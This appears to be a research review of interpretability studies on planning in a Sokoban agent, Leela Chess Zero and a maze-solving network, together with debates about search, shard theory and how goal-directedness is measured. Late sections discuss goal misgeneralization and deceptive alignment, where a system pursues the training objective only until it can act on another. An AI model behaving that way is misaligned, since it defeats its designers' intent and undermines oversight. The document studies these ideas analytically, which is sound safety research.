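The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited a layer of the network, adding the probe vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size also made the agent walk the long way in about 30% of levels, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it.

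These levels were simple and designed for the experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit on hard levels and changed the direction of a push as intended in 49% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if it could produce at least one other direction that didn't get the box stuck. If they stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed that instead.

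### How the agent builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the most detailed account of the mechanism, following the weights from one layer to the next. If the agent is going to push a box two squares down and then two to the right, a "down" channel is high on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel is high on the next two. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels like these. Erasing what they had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

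The route starts as short segments next to the boxes and targets. With each repetition, the weights extend these segments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Walls add negative values, which the same weights carry back along the segment, erasing a route that has run into an obstacle.

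Where two directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. To test this, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going right then down and the other down then right. Both were active at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of weights in four more networks they had trained separately.

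This account also let researchers change the agent's abilities in a predictable way. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which keeps longer routes stable.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

The Sokoban agent has memory, which makes it a poor match for the maze network, which has to choose each move in one pass. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, also works in one pass. The full engine adds an explicit tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the policy network, which turns a position into move probabilities, with the search switched off.

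"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela Chess Zero on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should influence the choice even though no piece is going there yet.

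The network stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test them one at a time. They made a small change to the board that affected the strong network's choice much more than the weak one's. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed board into the run on the original. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential of the other squares had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

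They also found a component that passes information from the follow-up square back to the first move's square. This connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, but in more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting it had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A simple probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

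*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these results to the player's third and fourth moves, though the signal for the fourth was faint. A network without memory can therefore look several moves ahead, so the maze network's lack of memory doesn't rule out look-ahead.

Leela's network is still very different from the maze network. Both have fifteen main layers, but Leela's has about thirty times as many parameters, and each of its layers can pass information between any two squares. Leela's network also learned to imitate the results of tree search, whereas the maze network learned only from reaching cheese.

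In an appendix, Bush and colleagues describe a Sokoban agent that is more similar to the maze network. It is purely convolutional, has no memory, and was trained using rewards alone. Its 24 residual blocks contain 48 convolutions. The probes for pushing boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and the probes for the agent's own movements up to about the sixteenth, as if the network were refining a plan from layer to layer. Edits could redirect this agent too, but they had to be four times as strong.

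Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the plan was still wrong at the tenth block, after twenty convolutions on an 8×8 board. Their result makes it more plausible that a convolutional network could learn to plan in one pass, but the maze network has only fifteen convolutions and a larger grid.

### Search or familiar patterns

It is less clear whether any of these networks performs search. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the Sokoban agent does not. They looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one. The amount of extra time that helped the agent in a level was also unrelated to how much work the search algorithm A* had to do to solve it.

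A year later, an overlapping team reached a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They argued that the strength of a route's activations works like a value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it, and that the agent is a real example of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues had described. The competition between routes supports this view, because the network represents alternatives and keeps one. But the "value" is odd because a route's activations don't weaken as it gets longer, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. Short routes usually win because their segments meet sooner, so the agent prefers them without computing their length. Researchers could exploit this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

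In chess, the main doubt is whether the network works out the consequences of a move or recognizes a combination it has learned. A network that had learned "give up the knight here, then mate with the rook there" would need to represent the mating square, just as one that worked out the consequences would. Cruz says his results can't settle whether this is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching". The component that passes information backwards matters most when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when a pawn takes a sacrificed knight. It matters much less when the follow-up lands on the square of the reply. A general method of looking ahead should not depend so heavily on which moves share a square.

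Some evidence points to a more general method. The same component handles later moves much as it handles earlier ones. Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that connect squares a knight's move apart, and others that do the same for bishops and rooks. They blocked information from the follow-up square from passing through the parts that matched the piece due to land there. In 60% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%, while blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to compute which moves the piece could make from a square it hasn't reached. Cruz suggests testing the network under slightly different rules, where familiar combinations would no longer work.

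Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made the other line's first move more likely. This suggests that the network looks ahead along both lines, but it isn't much evidence that it compares them, because the move probabilities must add up to one and lowering one raises the others. The component that passes information backwards also seems to handle each line separately.

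Looking ahead doesn't guarantee the right move either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) connected each layer of Leela's network directly to the output to see which move ranked highest at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the full network played another. In these puzzles, the follow-up move could still be read with up to 79% accuracy (90% in solved ones), and disrupting it still had an effect. The last layers had shifted towards safer play. When the researchers steered the activations away from safer play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

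Part of that gain may come simply from a push towards aggressive moves. More than three quarters of the solutions were checks, and a similar share were captures, so such a push would help even if it restored no lost calculation. In a separate set of puzzles, the same push solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Still, the intermediate layers had found the right move in all 8,648 puzzles in the first set, so the network can find the right move and still play a wrong one. The mouse might likewise compute a route to the cheese and go to the corner anyway.

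### The same tests on the maze network

These studies use four tests of planning, and the table shows the results for all three networks. "Not run" means that nobody seems to have published the experiment, so it isn't evidence that the maze network would fail the test.

| Test | Sokoban agent | Leela's policy network | Maze network |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation improves choices | Passed | Impossible (single pass) | Impossible (single pass, no memory) |
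| Researchers can decode future steps before the agent takes them | Passed | Passed | Not run |
| Editing a represented future step changes the present action | Passed | Passed, by disrupting the step | Not run for steps; partly passed for the destination |
| The network represents alternatives and compares them | Passed for competing routes, though the basis of comparison is disputed | Represents two lines; comparison unclear | Not run for routes; both targets influence the choice |

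Giving the maze network more time to compute can't help, because it has no memory and computes the same activations again if the mouse stays put. Leela's network can't benefit from waiting either, but it still looks ahead.

A researcher could vary the number of layers instead, as Sandmann and colleagues did. The last two residual blocks of the maze network don't change the size of the grid, so one could skip them and pass the earlier activations directly to the dense layer. If the network extends a route from layer to layer, the shortened version should make most of its extra mistakes at forks far from the target. In some mazes, the shortened network might go to the cheese while the full one goes to the corner, which would suggest that the last layers override a route the network had already found. Poor performance by the shortened network would be harder to interpret, because the dense layer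 never received such activations in training.

The cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found mark a place, and Betley's channels signal the next move, so neither represents a step after that move. The Sokoban agent has channels much like Betley's, one for each direction, that are active on the agent's own square. They predict the next action almost perfectly but are of little use for predicting later ones. These channels take their values from the route in the agent's path channels. Betley's channels might also take their values from a route, or they might take them from a set of rules about nearby corridors.

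The probes that Bush and colleagues used would be easy to adapt. A probe would use the activations at each square to predict whether the mouse will pass through it and in which direction it will leave. The test would need the same comparison with probes on the raw picture, as well as squares where the route goes down or left, because a probe could score well in most mazes by always guessing up or right. If the probe worked on those squares, the distance at which it began to fail would indicate how far ahead the network computes the route.

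**Editing a future step.** Moving the signal for the cheese often changes where the mouse goes, but doesn't show whether the network represents the steps on the way. Switching off Betley's "up" channel changes the next move, which is all the channel represents. No one has yet found a representation of a future step in the maze network, so no one can edit one.

The chess method of testing one square at a time could be used on the maze network without first finding where it represents a plan. A researcher could take two mazes that differ only in one distant wall, which determines the correct branch at a fork. Copying activations from one maze into the other, one small patch at a time, would show which places affect the mouse's choice at the fork. If the network follows the corridors, patches along the route from the wall to the fork should matter more than others that are just as close in a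 straight line. The choice of layer would matter because the dense layer reads from every position, so the information doesn't need to travel back to the mouse.

The Sokoban agent can choose between routes for its boxes, but the mazes have no loops, so the mouse has only one route to the cheese. It can only compare the branches of a fork, or the cheese with the top-right corner. Edits to the cheese and top-right signals show that both targets influence its choice. But a simple rule, such as "go to the corner unless the cheese signal is strong", would also respond to both edits.

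Cruz's experiment could be adapted to separate these explanations. At forks where the mouse is about equally likely to turn towards the cheese or the corner, the researcher would disrupt the activations partway along each branch and record the mouse's first step. Under the simple rule, disrupting the corridor to the corner should not change the first step as long as the cheese signal stays the same. If disruptions on both branches changed it, the network would be using information about what lies along each branch. As in chess, that alone wouldn't establish that the network compares the two routes before it computes the final move probabilities.

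## Arguments about whether pursuing a goal requires search

The mouse often reaches distant cheese in mazes unlike those it trained on, and nobody has found search inside the network that steers it. Someone who thinks learned rules are enough can turn this into a short argument:

1. The mouse competently pursues goals off-distribution.
2. The network that steers it runs no internal search.
3. Therefore, a system can competently pursue goals off-distribution without internal search.

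The conclusion follows from the premises, because one counterexample refutes the claim that such pursuit always requires search. But premise 1 is more modest than it sounds, and nobody has established premise 2.

### Checking the argument

The test mazes differ from the training mazes only in where the cheese is. The same generator builds the walls, and the mouse still starts at the bottom left. A mouse that walks to the corner is doing what it practised throughout training, so its success is weak evidence about how it handles new situations. Its trips to the cheese are better evidence, because when it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, it usually left the route to the corner at a turn that would nearly always have been wrong in training.

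The word "competently" also has to be used carefully. In a maze without loops, a mouse that never turns back has always taken the shortest route to wherever it ends up. Even an aimless mouse therefore looks purposeful to an observer who picks its goal afterwards. This problem doesn't arise for the cheese and the corner, because researchers had singled them out in advance. On a route with ten forks, each with two ways onwards, an aimless mouse that never turned back would choose correctly every time in about one run in 1,000. In seed 0, the mouse settled at a place on the right-hand side that nobody had expected, so it is harder to say what it was pursuing.

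Premise 2 is an open question, because the network has enough layers for some kinds of search. A weaker premise, that the network has too few layers to search the longest routes in the largest mazes, is easier to defend. If the mouse reliably chose correctly at forks where every branch was too long for any search that fits in the network's layers, the argument would succeed for those forks. The published success rates don't separate those forks from easier ones.

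The answer also depends on what "requires" means. If it means that no other mechanism could pursue a goal, the claim is false regardless of how the maze network works, because a table with the right move for every square of every maze would guide the mouse perfectly without comparing any options. But there are more than 10⁷⁰ possible 25×25 mazes, so no such table would fit into 3.5 million parameters. The interesting claim is about what training produces in networks of realistic size. For that claim, the mouse is one example from a narrow environment where a few rules about corridors may work well.

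Hubinger and colleagues were considering broader environments than mazes. They compare training to evolution, which gave plants heuristics but gave humans brains that also run goal-directed optimization. They credit this optimization with behaviour completely new to the evolutionary process, such as building computers. Nothing the mouse does is that new. Even a sound version of the numbered argument would leave open whether learned rules could produce such new behaviour.

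### What the two sides count as a goal

Hubinger and colleagues would want to know whether premise 2 is true before discussing the mouse's goal. They distinguish the objective that a searching system uses to choose its outputs from the "behavioral objective" that an observer would infer by watching a system. Any object, including a brick, has a behavioral objective, but for a system that doesn't search, it may amount to "do whatever this system does", which doesn't help predict anything.

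Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who worked on the experiments that produced the maze network, compared this approach with one they credit to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Under the first approach, the central problem is that a trained system may contain an objective that differs from the one its designers trained it on. Under Shah's approach, the problem is that a system may stay capable in new situations while doing something its designers don't want. This could happen because the system searches for ways to achieve the wrong objective, or because it relies on a collection of heuristics that used to work.

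Koch and Langosco saw a weakness in inferring objectives from behaviour. If any function counts as an objective, an observer can always find one that the system pursues perfectly, so the system can never fail at its own goal. They also warned that powerful AI systems might act on a complex mix of heuristics, in which case reasoning about their objectives would be of little use. Under Shah's approach, the mouse's trips to the corner are a worrying kind of failure whether or not premise 2 is true.

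Turner distinguishes making decisions based on modelled consequences from running "a relatively crisp search procedure" for an objective that stays the same in every situation. He thinks an agent made of shards can do a great deal of the first without the second. If researchers found that the maze network computes routes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, premise 2 would be false and the numbered argument would fail, but the finding would still be consistent with Turner's view of the mouse.

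Turner's critics disagree with him mainly about more capable systems. The commenter who proposed the DreamerV3 wager expects such systems to be easiest to predict by assuming a single objective. Turner replied that even GPT-4 and humans are easier to predict as collections of shards. Neither said how to measure which description predicts better, so it's hard to see how they could have settled a bet on it. Not everyone who worries about powerful AI holds the single-objective view. One researcher, who thinks most of the alignment problem is about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, denies assuming that practical AI systems will be neatly organized around one objective.

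### What readers predicted

TurnTrout posted his questionnaire about a week before the results came out on 11 March 2023. His team had already finished its first round of experiments, so only the readers were predicting blind, although one of them had talked to the team about its findings. Four readers gave probabilities for the three descriptions of the network's goals. The last column gives each reader's Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between their probabilities and the outcome. This assumes the team was right that the network has several contextual goals. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving each option one third scores 0.67.

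| Reader's guess about the mouse | One objective that it plans over | Several contextual goals | Something weirder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right in general, and to cheese when near it | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Many filters that push it up and right | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.26 |
| Starts with a hard-coded "up and to the right" | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.14 |
| Signals spread from cheese and mouse, plus heuristics | 0.5% | No figure | 99% | – |

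Nobody gave the single objective more than 10%, but some readers may still have expected search. The reader who gave it only 0.5% also imagined signals spreading through the maze, which is the most search-like mechanism in the table.

The scores depend on the team judging the answer to its own question. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several context-dependent goals, but the team also wrote in its blog post that these goals are richer than "cheese" and "corner", which is somewhat closer to "something weirder". Another question was whether the team would conclude that the network combines a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one. Four readers put the probability at 60% to 70%. A fifth wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number.

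Predictions about distances are easier to grade. One reader gave a 90% chance that, other things being equal, the mouse would take the cheese more often when the cheese was closer to the corner in a straight line. This was the strongest effect in the data. The same reader gave a 92% chance to the same prediction for path distance to the corner, but that coefficient has the opposite sign in the six-variable regression. The variables are so correlated that this is only weak evidence against the prediction. The reader also gave a 40% chance that the length of the path from the decision square to the cheese matters only because a longer path gives the mouse more chances to go wrong at random. The results from the hand-edited mazes count against this.

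Another reader expected, mostly wrongly, that only the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter, perhaps with a sharp cutoff at five squares. The reader who scored best in the table correctly predicted that the distance between the cheese and its old region would matter. That reader also expected the mouse to wander if the cheese was in the bottom-right or top-left corner, but in seed 95,942 the arrows lead to cheese in the bottom-right corner.

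Readers disagreed sharply about how often the mouse's most likely move leads to the square the value head rates highest. This question bears more directly on search, because the two would match if the network chose moves by comparing the value head's estimates. One reader gave an 85% chance that they would match at three quarters or more of the decision squares, and another gave 20%. The team said that it had worked on measuring the agreement, but left the results out of its first post.

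### Did shard theory predict the findings?

Turner had used a maze to explain shard theory before his team published its results. He imagined training an agent in a maze whose exit was somewhere in the right half and might be red. He expected the agent to learn one component that pushes it to the right and another that pushes it towards red things. It would go right when nothing red was visible and head for red squares otherwise, doing both competently.

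Hubinger and colleagues had used nearly the same example in 2019. In theirs, every door in the training mazes is red, and the agent then enters mazes with blue doors and with red objects that aren't doors. They say it might generalize by reliably going either to the doors or to the red objects. The maze network behaves more like Turner's imagined agent than like either of theirs. But Hubinger and colleagues were illustrating how a learned objective can differ from the intended one, and did not say that every trained network would end up with a single objective.

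Shard theory therefore predicted the broad outcome in advance, but it did less well on the details. Turner later recalled predicting that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the top-right block, which was correct. He also recalled predicting that it would tend to go to the block and look for cheese once there, but in most of the mazes where it had to choose, it turned off towards cheese outside the block. The straight-line effect that shard theory had led him to look for proved doubtful. Nobody predicted the third destination in seed 0, although a theory that allows any number of shards can accommodate it.

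A critic complained that Turner used words such as "motivation" without defining them, so it was hard to tell which findings would count against his theory. For all the critic could tell, shards might be small agents that each have a utility function and take turns. Turner answered that his reasoning was informal but that others could still check its predictions. He agreed that the theory needed to be more precise and said he had started the maze project for that reason.

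The readers' answers suggest a different problem, which is that the broad prediction was not very distinctive. Suppose the chance that the mouse's target depends on context is 95% under shard theory, 85% under a plain expectation of "a pile of heuristics", and 5% under the view that the mouse has one fixed target. The finding then multiplies the odds of shard theory over the heuristics view by only 1.12, but multiplies its odds over the fixed-target view by 19. The mouse's behaviour is good evidence against a fixed preference for cheese or corner, and much weaker evidence for shard theory over other accounts that involve learned rules.

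One member of the team said he would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, though he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit the theory deserved. A theory can deserve credit for suggesting useful experiments even if competing theories would have predicted the same results.

### How the mouse could support the other side

Someone who thinks that coherent goals need search can accept all of these findings and cite the mouse as support. Hubinger and colleagues expect a searching system to keep pursuing its objective when circumstances change, because it computes its behaviour directly from that objective. A system without search lacks this source of consistency, so we should expect it to pursue its goals inconsistently in unfamiliar situations. The mouse does this, so it fits this view if the network really runs no search.

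Limited skill might explain some of this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that an agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. A mouse that misses cheese at the far end of a large maze may have lost its way. But in seed 59,195 the mouse heads for the corner from three squares north of the cheese. It should be able to make such a short trip to the cheese, so its target does change.

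The objection therefore succeeds in defending the claim that coherence requires search. If coherence means keeping the same target in different situations, the mouse lacks it and so isn't a counterexample. But the mouse gives the claim little positive support, because most accounts of the network that involve learned rules also predict inconsistency, and a network that searched for routes could be just as inconsistent about where to go.

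Defenders of the numbered argument can reply that inconsistency between mazes doesn't make any single run less purposeful. In the largest mazes, reaching the corner takes at least 48 correct steps, and the network has to compute each one afresh. A system also doesn't need a consistent goal to defeat its designers' purpose. If the mouse walks competently to the corner, it has failed to get the cheese in that maze, even if it gets the cheese in others.

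This reply works for goal misgeneralization, but other dangers depend on a system having a consistent objective. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues the training objective only as a means to some other objective. Such a system has to keep that other objective during training while behaving as if it had a different one, and then act on it later in different circumstances. This would be hard for a system whose target depends on what is in front of it. So the mouse can be an example of goal misgeneralization without being an example of deceptive alignment.

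| | "Coherent" means within one run (the mouse mostly qualifies) | "Coherent" means across situations (it doesn't) |
|---|---|---|
| The network runs no search | Coherence doesn't require search | No counterexample; the inconsistency is what defenders of search expect |
| The network searches for routes | No counterexample; the mouse may owe its competence to search | Search isn't enough for coherence |

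Only the top-left cell supports the numbered argument. The bottom-right cell would count against the view that search brings a stable objective. Hubinger and colleagues left both possibilities open in their footnote about whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Measuring coherence

Researchers who have recently tried to measure goal-directedness have also had to choose between the two meanings. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores a system's purpose partly by how consistent its actions are from one turn to the next, which is closer to coherence within one run. The protocol's lowest level is for systems with "no goal representation" whose behaviour is purely reactive. The maze network shows that a purely reactive system can still represent a goal. It reacts only to the current picture, yet it has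 channels that mark the location of the cheese, and the mouse follows them.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests coherence across situations. The researchers had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move to a goal square in grids of five sizes and six wall densities. They then mirrored each grid, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, so an agent that pursues the goal should do equally well. The researchers found no significant difference on any measure.

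The maze network would probably fail this test, because rotating a training maze by half a turn puts the cheese at the bottom left, as far as possible from the corner that attracts the mouse. But an agent can behave coherently under one set of changes and still be drawn to irrelevant objects, as even the language model was. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

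A definition by MacDermott and colleagues can count the network as goal-directed or not, depending on how an observer applies it. They call a system goal-directed towards some objective to the extent that "it is optimizing this objective" is a good prediction of what it does. If we look only at the choice at the decision square, and assume that the mouse reaches the cheese whenever it chooses it, an observer who knows nothing about the mouse faces one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and allows for its 71.4% success rate, still faces 0.86 bits. Across mazes, the assumption therefore removes only 0.14 bits per choice.

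Now suppose that the observer knows which target the mouse has chosen and predicts the rest of the run. If each later fork has three exits, and the mouse takes the correct one 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, knowing the target removes about one bit of the observer's uncertainty at each fork. The mouse looks strongly goal-directed in this calculation, although it looked barely goal-directed in the first.

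Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use a mouse and its cheese to argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In one example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random moves are as good as any. In another, they ask whether a mouse that wants this piece of cheese would also want cheese in a different grid. Their criticism is strongest for the maze network, where the answer depends on the grid. An observer can describe the network as inconsistent about cheese, or can build that inconsistency into the goal and describe the network as consistently pursuing an objective that values cheese more when it is near the corner.

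Rajcic and Søgaard note that it is also hard to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it using methods based on a model's internal states. For example, a network whose goal is to reach cheese wherever it is and one whose goal is to reach cheese mainly near the corner could both use the cheese-tracking channels.

Their conclusion that goal-directedness measures only the fit between a model and a system still leaves questions of fact, such as how often the mouse achieves a given objective in a given set of mazes. People are free to choose the objective, but they can limit that freedom by naming the objective before they see the results. The mouse fails a test that requires a coherent mouse to seek cheese in every maze. In many mazes it passes a weaker test, which requires only that its moves lead from most squares to either the cheese or the corner, and researchers can then ask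 whether it does so by searching.
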